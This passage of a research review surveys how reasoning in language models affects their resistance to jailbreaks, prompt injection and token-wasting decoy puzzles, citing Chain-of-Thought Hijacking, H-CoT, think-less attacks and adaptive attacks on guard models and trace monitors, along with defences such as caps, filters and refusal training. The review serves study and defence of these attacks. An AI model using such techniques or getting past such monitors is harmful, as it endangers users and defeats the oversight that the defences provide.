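Yang's evidence is weaker than those counts suggest. The AutoDAN results are almost identical for the two sets of requests, which may be a copying error. The judges' instructions also include an example answer that contains a reasoning trace. If the judges saw the traces, some of the increase may come from harmful text in the reasoning rather than in the final answer.

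Yang's study also shows that comparing poorly matched models can mislead. With GCG, turning on reasoning in Qwen3-1.7B raised the attack's success rate from 6% to 33%. When Yang compared two different models of about the same size, the rate was 3% for a short-answer Qwen2.5 and 86% for a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Most of that larger gap may be due to the short-answer model's safety training.

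Mao and colleagues offer an explanation for how reasoning can do harm. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analyzed, the model identified the danger early in its reasoning but then justified answering anyway, a failure they call self-jailbreak. In more than half of these cases, the justification was that a warning would make the answer safe enough. In most of the rest, it was that the user had an innocent purpose, such as education.

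A self-jailbreak in the trace doesn't mean that reasoning caused the failure. Qwen3-32B gave harmful answers to 30.9% of the prompts with reasoning off and 41.5% with it on. The net increase of 10.6 points is about a quarter of the failures with reasoning on. The model would probably have given harmful answers to many of the other prompts even with reasoning off.

Reasoning may not help models recognize attacks. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tested how well models classify prompts as attacks or not. Every model had a higher F1 score, which penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms, with reasoning off. However, the Claude and Gemini models had only 1,024 tokens for reasoning and the GPT models used low reasoning effort, so the result is weak evidence about longer reasoning.

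These results don't hold for every model. Reasoning protected gpt-oss-20B against the jailbreak that Hoang and colleagues tested, perhaps because OpenAI had trained the model to recall safety rules.

### Developers' own figures

Anthropic has published prompt injection results for several models with reasoning on and off. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter* reproduces the coding results from an earlier card, and *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarizes tests in which models operated a computer through its screen. The figures below are for models without added protection against injection.

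| Model | Task | Attempts | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Coding | 1 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Opus 4.5 | Coding | Any of 200 | 17.5% | 10.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | Any of 200 | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 1 | 20.0% | 17.8% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Computer use | 1 | 14.4% | 12.0% |
| Mythos Preview | Computer use | 1 | 0.39% | 0.43% |
| Opus 5 | Coding | Average of 200 | 3.61% | 2.68% |
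| Sonnet 5 | Coding | Average of 200 | 0.15% | 0.30% |

Reasoning usually helped a little, but the differences are small and some may be due to chance. Anthropic tested Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 on 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The attacker eventually succeeded against Opus 5 in 29 scenarios without reasoning and 27 with it, and against Sonnet 5 in 4 without reasoning and 7 with it. When Anthropic added detectors for injected instructions, the attacker succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 7 scenarios without reasoning and 5 with it.

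The choice of model and the attacker's persistence mattered much more. Attacks on Fable 5.1, which Anthropic tested only with reasoning, succeeded in 9.26% of attempts on the same coding scenarios, about 30 times the rate for Sonnet 5 with reasoning. VentureBeat reports that the success rate against Opus 4.6 in computer use, with reasoning on, rose from 17.8% after one attempt to 78.6% after 200.

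On one outside benchmark, by contrast, reasoning made Opus 4.6 more vulnerable. Some older figures for the Claude 5 models are wrong. Gray Swan, the security company that ran the coding tests, found that its earlier runs labeled "without thinking" had used reasoning because Anthropic had changed the default setting. The table uses the corrected results.

Comparable figures for jailbreaks are hard to find. When Anthropic tested its Opus and Sonnet models on harmful computer tasks, it averaged their refusal rates with and without reasoning, so the result can't be used to compare the two settings.

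### Does the type of attack explain the disagreement?

Young suggests that the studies may conflict because reasoning helps against general attacks, by giving the model time to notice the manipulation, but hurts against attacks designed to exploit reasoning. Young's own result fits the first half of this explanation, and H-CoT, an attack that tampers with a model's safety reasoning, seems to fit the second. According to the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated with newer attacks), H-CoT reduced refusals from 98% to below 2% on models including o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

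Two of the studies that Young cites don't fit the proposal. Young lists Mao and colleagues' work as evidence that reasoning weakens safety, but they used general jailbreak prompts. Young also cites Krishna and colleagues for DeepSeek's lower average attack success rate with reasoning. Yet TAP, a general attack that predates these reasoning models, succeeded on 4% of attempts against DeepSeek's short-answer model and 82% against R1.

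The reasoning model was far more vulnerable to TAP than its short-answer relative in the DeepSeek and Qwen families, but less vulnerable in the Llama family. All three faced the same attack, so the type of attack can't explain the difference. GAMBIT is evidence against the second half of the proposal. Hu and colleagues designed it to exploit reasoning, but it worked about as well on short-answer models and much less well on o4-mini, a reasoning model.

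A better explanation would include what developers trained each model to do with its reasoning. A model trained to check requests against safety rules can use extra reasoning to enforce them, while one trained mainly to find ways to complete tasks may use it to find an excuse for answering. This fits the contrast between gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3, but nobody has tested it by giving the same model both kinds of training and running the same attacks. The type of attack probably still matters, since reasoning made every model family in Krishna and colleagues' study more resistant to requests for malware and to code that attacks web pages.

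### Measuring overall risk

An attack that depends on long reasoning can't show by itself that reasoning models are riskier overall. A model that doesn't reason may be immune to that attack but more vulnerable to others. Let s(a, M) be the success rate of attack a against model M. An attacker who can choose any attack will pick the one that works best, so the model's risk against that attacker is

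risk(M) = the highest value of s(a, M) over all available attacks.

These invented success rates show why the choice of attack matters.

| Attack | Short-answer model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 60% | 20% |
| Automated rewriting | 40% | 35% |
| Long puzzle | 0% | 50% |
| Best attack | 60% | 50% |

An attacker free to choose any attack would succeed more often against the short-answer model, but a study of the puzzle attack alone would make the reasoning model look much worse. The puzzle does raise the reasoning model's risk from 35% to 50%. If a tenth of attackers knew about it and the rest used role-play, the average success rate would be 54% against the short-answer model and 23% against the reasoning model.

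The same problem affects studies that use only old attacks. Researchers developed many of those against short-answer models, so a low success rate against a reasoning model may mean only that nobody has adapted the attack yet.

A fair comparison would use several models that can run with reasoning on or off. Separate teams with equal budgets would attack each setting, using any method, including ones designed for that setting. Judges would see only the final answers and any actions taken, without knowing the setting. The researchers would report attack success after one, ten and 200 attempts. They would also count refusals of harmless requests, because a model could resist every attack by refusing everything, which would make it useless.

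Even then, turning reasoning off might put a model into a mode that received less safety training. A developer could use the comparison to choose a setting for that model, but not to learn how the model would have behaved if it had never learned to reason. Outside researchers also can't run this comparison on models whose reasoning customers can't turn off.

Anthropic's coding test comes fairly close to this design for prompt injection. It compares the same models on the same scenarios and allows 200 attempts at each. But Gray Swan trained the attacker on earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged, so it never adapted to either setting.

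## Can defences limit reasoning without losing its protection?

A cap on reasoning tokens limits how many a slowdown attack can waste, but it can also remove the protection that longer reasoning provides. Wu and colleagues found that most of the open models they tested ignored planted instructions more often when allowed to reason longer. A developer who lowers the cap to stop decoy puzzles from wasting tokens may therefore make prompt injection easier. The alternative is to cut only wasted reasoning, which requires a way to recognize it.

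### Attacks that shorten reasoning

Some attackers want the model to reason less. Zaremba and colleagues describe a "think less" attack, in which the attacker's text leads the model to cut its reasoning short and make mistakes it would otherwise have caught. Human testers found wording that had this effect. The researchers added it to a many-shot attack with 64 false examples, enough to fool the models when they reasoned little, and compared the results with those of an ordinary many-shot attack.

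The added wording was very effective on o1-mini but much less so on o1-preview, probably because it shortened o1-mini's reasoning far more. The researchers warn that other wording might work on o1-preview.

The researchers also checked whether their other attacks worked by shortening the reasoning. Most left its length about the same, and a few made it longer. A developer who asks for more reasoning will therefore usually get it, even under attack. A low cap, however, shortens the reasoning on every difficult request without the attacker having to do so.

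### Cleaning up retrieved text

An application that removes a decoy before the model reads it doesn't need to limit the reasoning. Kumar and colleagues first tried three guard models, which screen text for attacks: Llama Guard, GA Guard and a commercial product from Lakera. None flagged the decoys. Guard models look for forbidden content or typical signs of an attack, and a decoy math problem may contain neither.

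The researchers then had GPT-4o filter the text to keep only what was relevant to the question, and in a separate test they paraphrased the text. They tested both defences on the MuSR stories against the context-agnostic version of OverThink, which fits any page, and the context-aware version, which ties the puzzle to the page's subject.

| Defense | Attack | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy | Answers on topic |
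|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 540 | 60% | 100% |
| None, or any guard model | Context-agnostic | 3,710 | 100% | 100% |
| Filtering | Context-agnostic | 3,030 | 0% | 0% |
| Filtering | Context-aware | 450 | 30% | 100% |
| Paraphrasing | Context-agnostic | 250 | 50% | 100% |
| Paraphrasing | Context-aware | 820 | 40% | 100% |

Filtering stopped the context-aware attack from wasting tokens but halved accuracy, probably because GPT-4o removed facts that the attacker had included in the puzzle. (The paper's text reports 40% accuracy, but it also describes the loss as roughly half, which matches the table.) Filtering made the results of the context-agnostic attack worse. The model still reasoned at length, and all its answers were wrong and off topic. GPT-4o may have kept the puzzle and removed the story, since the planted text presents the puzzle as essential.

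In tests by Kumar and colleagues, paraphrasing eliminated the extra reasoning from one attack and left only 280 extra tokens from the other, but accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. They call the defences they tested largely ineffective, which understates how well paraphrasing reduced the extra reasoning.

These accuracy figures are unreliable. The model oddly did better under attack than on clean text, and every figure is a multiple of 10%, which suggests the test had only about ten questions. The researchers also don't report how the defences affect accuracy on clean text. That effect matters more to most developers, because nearly all the pages their applications read are clean.

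Paraphrasing also costs money. At GPT-5's price of $10 per million output tokens, rewriting a 7,500-token article costs 7.5 cents, more than the roughly 3 cents that the decoy added in the FreshQA tests. Using a model at a tenth of the price would reduce the cost to 0.75 cents per query, but this would save money only if more than about a quarter of queries involved a decoy.

### Budgets and caps

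Kumar and colleagues suggest another defence, which they did not test. The application would use only the user's question to estimate how much reasoning a request needs, and would set the reasoning budget before the model reads any outside text. An attacker who controls a web page could not then raise the budget by making the page look difficult.

The application also has to enforce the budget. Gu and colleagues describe one method that estimates a budget and writes it into the prompt, and another that asks the model to be concise, which shortened responses by about 48%. Both rely on the model to comply, so planted instructions could compete with them. Software that stops the model at a fixed number of tokens doesn't have this weakness. Gu and colleagues say it is not yet established how well such budget methods resist slowdown attacks.

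A question often doesn't show how much reasoning it needs. "Who is the murderer?" is as short as most questions about a Wikipedia passage, but o1 used about eight times as many reasoning tokens on the murder mysteries as on the Wikipedia questions. A request to fix a bug could need far more or far less. Estimating the reasoning budget from the question also doesn't help against ReasoningBomb, where the attacker writes the question.

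A fixed cap on reasoning avoids the need to estimate how much each request requires, but it can cut off legitimate work. If an application limits reasoning to 4,000 tokens per request and output costs $10 per million tokens, the reasoning for each request costs at most $0.04, excluding the input and the final answer.

| Request | Reasoning needed | Cost without cap | Cost with cap | Result with cap |
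|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine question | 600 | 0.6 cents | 0.6 cents | Answered |
| Routine question with decoy | 7,100 | 7.1 cents | 4 cents | No answer |
| Hard but legitimate task | 12,000 | 12 cents | 4 cents | No answer |

A cap on reasoning length limits how many tokens the model generates in response to the decoy, but the user with the routine question no longer gets an answer. The attack was meant to stay hidden, but with the cap it causes an outage that the user can see.

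Suppose a million requests include 1,000 with decoys and 20,000 hard tasks. The cap saves $31 on the decoys, but the developer spends $800 on hard tasks that the cap cuts off. If the developer reruns the failed requests without a cap, the $800 is wasted and each decoy costs 11.1 cents instead of 7.1.

A developer who runs an open-weight model could use budget forcing to make it stop reasoning at 4,000 tokens and answer. The model might still answer the routine question correctly, since that takes little reasoning. But it would answer the hard task after a third of the reasoning it needed, and it would have less chance to detect an injection.

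Liu and colleagues found that caps also give providers only partial protection. In their simulated server, the puzzles reduced the number of honest requests served per minute by 29% even with a cap of 4,000 tokens. The researchers consider such low caps impractical for many reasoning models because they cut off difficult work. The simulation doesn't measure that harm, since all its honest requests were simple factual questions.

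Providers could also limit how many tokens each user can use, which *Inducing Overthink* proposes but does not test. This would restrain an attacker who sends puzzles from one account, but not one who has hundreds. It could backfire against OverThink, because the wasted tokens would count towards the limit of the innocent user whose question led the model to the altered page.

### Watching for unusual reasoning

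Defenders can monitor the number of reasoning tokens without cutting the reasoning short, even with closed models. An unusually long trace could indicate a decoy, and Zaremba and colleagues point out that an unusually short one could indicate a think-less attack.

The main problem with an alarm based on reasoning length is false alarms. Suppose one request in 1,000 contains a decoy, and the developer sets the alarm at a length that 1% of clean requests exceed. A million requests would then produce about 10,000 false alarms and at most 1,000 real ones, so at least nine in ten alarms would be false. Recording which pages the model read would help, since a page that repeatedly comes with long reasoning is more suspicious than a single long response. An attacker could still stay below the threshold by using a smaller puzzle.

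Reading the trace should be more informative, since the model works through the whole decoy there. Kumar and colleagues suggest having a smaller model check it for signs of manipulation. For a closed model, only the provider can check the full trace. The researchers also warn that models under pressure can write more cryptic traces, but did not test whether this would hide a decoy.

An attack is harder to spot when the puzzle is the user's whole request. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o read only the first 2,000 tokens of each response, since a check at the end would come too late to cut the reasoning short. It flagged 1.3% of responses to ReasoningBomb puzzles and 1.1% of responses to ordinary competition problems. The puzzles are hard problems that the model was really trying to solve, so its responses looked normal.

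Methods for saving tokens in normal use may not recognize decoy problems planted by an attacker. *ROM* (2026) trains a detector to spot overthinking from a model's internal activity as it writes. Its training labels count everything up to the first correct solution as useful reasoning, including failed attempts, and only later text as overthinking. The detector might therefore classify all of a model's work on a planted Sudoku as useful until the model first solves it. To avoid this, the detector would also need to learn whether the user asked about the problem.

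*When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) targets attacks more directly. Its method, RADAR, tracks how the model's attention moves between the prompt and its own output, and intervenes when the pattern suggests uncontrolled reasoning. The paper evaluates how well this suppresses attacks and whether it preserves useful reflection. Like ROM, RADAR needs access to the model's internal activity, so customers of closed models can't add it themselves.

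### Controlling both the request and the reasoning

Jailbreaks such as Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, which puts a long puzzle before a harmful request, call for a different defense because the user supplies the malicious text. *Capability-Routed Guard*, from August 2026, describes a system that developers can put around a closed model without seeing its reasoning. It works in five steps:

1. A controller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash in the main tests, reads the prompt and separates the user's actual task from the surrounding material. It keeps any evidence of danger, but treats supplied examples, role assignments and reasoning as untrusted and does not automatically pass them on as instructions.
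2. The controller scores the risk from 0 to 5, based on whether a faithful answer would give someone a usable harmful capability. The system blocks high-risk requests, restricts ambiguous ones and passes low-risk ones. It can also restrict a seemingly low-risk request if the prompt has a suspicious structure.
3. The main model receives a cleaned-up version of any request that the system hasn't blocked. Low-risk requests get the normal reasoning budget. Restricted ones get 1,024 reasoning tokens on Gemini or low effort on OpenAI's models.
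4. An audit called TraceCheck compares the visible reasoning and the answer with the task identified in step 1. It blocks responses that have drifted towards something harmful, but ignores minor oddities when the risk is low.
5. If the main model or the provider's filter refuses a request that the controller considered harmless, a fallback model gives a short, restricted answer.

The researchers tested the system against five jailbreaks, including SEAL, which hides requests in layers of ciphers, and FicDetail, which hides them in detailed fiction. The results below are for Gemini 2.5 Pro on HarmBench requests.

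| Attack | No defense | Best of five other defenses | Capability-Routed Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Thought Hijacking | 100% | 55% | 12% |
| SEAL | 100% | 42% | 4% |
| FicDetail | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Mousetrap | 78% | 1% | 0% |
| AutoRAN | 57% | 8% | 2% |

Success rates were also 15% or less in all the tests on o4-mini. The tests without defences independently reproduced Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, with a success rate of 100% on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared with the 99% that Zhao and colleagues reported. As in the original study, the attacker could revise its prompts repeatedly, so the reproduction doesn't show whether the attack succeeded because of the length of the reasoning.

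The system refused harmless requests somewhat more often. On XSTest, a set of safe requests that sound dangerous, refusals rose from 11.4% to 12.0% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.8% to 8.8% on o4-mini. On ordinary conversations, they rose by about one percentage point. A better controller reduced both successful attacks and refusals of harmless requests. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as its own controller, the hijacking attack succeeded 9% of the time and XSTest refusals fell to 3.2%, well below the rate with no defense. Refusals can fall below that rate because the fallback answers safe requests that the main model refuses.

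It is unclear how much the reasoning limit contributes. Removing TraceCheck raised the hijacking attack's success rate from 12% to 26%, and replacing the structured analysis with a simple prompt filter raised XSTest refusals from 12.0% to 28.4%. The paper's discussion of these tests describes no comparable effect from the reasoning limit. Zhao and colleagues' attack also worked about as well on GPT-5-mini at minimal reasoning effort as at high effort, so low effort alone is probably a weak defence.

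The paper describes the system's delay as competitive with other defences, but it measured delay only on harmful requests that the defences stopped, many of which never reached the main model. An ordinary user has to wait for the controller, the main model and the audit.

The researchers tested the system against an adaptive attacker that had the controller's instructions and routing rules. The attacker wrote prompts to hide the harm, exploit ambiguity about the task and trigger the fallback. More of these prompts got past the controller, but TraceCheck caught enough of the responses to keep the final success rate the same. This is encouraging, but the researchers designed both the defence and the attack, and they acknowledge that this one test doesn't establish security against every strategy. An attacker who concentrated on fooling TraceCheck might do better.

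Adding a guard model gives attackers another model to slow down. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that attackers can greatly prolong a guard model's reasoning. They also found that capping this reasoning forces developers to choose between allowing unchecked actions and blocking legitimate ones.

### Training models to keep refusing

A model that refused reliably after any amount of reasoning would need outside controls less. Zhao and colleagues call for safety mechanisms that hold up over long traces, but training a model to reason can weaken its refusals. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) compared models trained on math problems with long worked reasoning and models trained on the same problems and solutions without it. When given harmful requests, the models trained with long reasoning reasoned their way to answering in 67.3% of responses,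 compared with 31.0% for models trained without it and 6.3% before either kind of training.

One solution is to have the model decide whether to refuse before it starts reasoning. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, describe a method called PreSafe. They record which requests a safe model refuses, such as the same reasoning model with its reasoning switched off, and train a small classifier to predict those refusals. They then train the reasoning model so that its internal state contains enough information to make the same prediction before it writes any reasoning. They also train it to refuse harmful requests immediately and to reason as usual about harmless ones. The classifier isn't needed after training, so the method adds no delay.

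PreSafe reduced the success rate of PAIR, an automated jailbreak, against Qwen3-8B from 61.7% to 0%. On StrongREJECT's harmful requests, the rate fell from 26.4% to 4.5%. With PreSafe, the rate was at most 7.1% for all six models on these two tests and two others, which used odd added text and handwritten jailbreaks.

None of these four tests is designed to draw out a long, unrelated trace. In principle, an early decision should help against refusal dilution, because the model would refuse before the puzzle could weaken the refusal signal. But the model would then be unable to discover harm through reasoning. In Fu and colleagues' tests, for example, GPT-oss-120b responded safely to harmful requests split into fragments far more often at high effort than at low. A model that decided before putting the fragments together would probably miss many of these requests.

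Training for immediate refusal can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that one such method, DirectRefusal, made the very small Qwen3-0.6B refuse 83.6% of those in XSTest. ThinkSafe instead trains a model on safety reasoning it generated itself, and the paper reports a better balance between safety and reasoning ability.

Another defence lets the model reason but corrects it when necessary. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026), a second model scores the reasoning for safety as it develops. If the score falls too low, the system inserts a short reminder to think safely. This reduced one image-reading model's jailbreak rate from 63.3% to 5.7%. The paper also reports similar accuracy on a visual math test with the method (65.0%) and without it (65.2%). Correcting the first one to three reasoning steps was usually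 enough. However, a puzzle prompt might fill those steps with harmless work, so the second model would have to keep scoring the reasoning until it reached the harmful request.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tries to give a model several internal mechanisms for refusal, so that an attacker who suppresses one may still face the others. The researchers identify the mechanisms that produce refusal, disable all those found so far, train the model to refuse without them, and repeat the process. The added mechanisms would help if long reasoning weakens only one mechanism, but they might not if it draws the model's attention away from the harmful request, because all of them could then weaken together.

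A limited search of work published up to December 2026 found no training method that researchers had tested after tens of thousands of tokens of unrelated reasoning. Researchers could test this by having a model, before and after safety training, continue from Zhao and colleagues' puzzle traces, then counting how often it refuses the harmful request and how often it still answers a harmless one.
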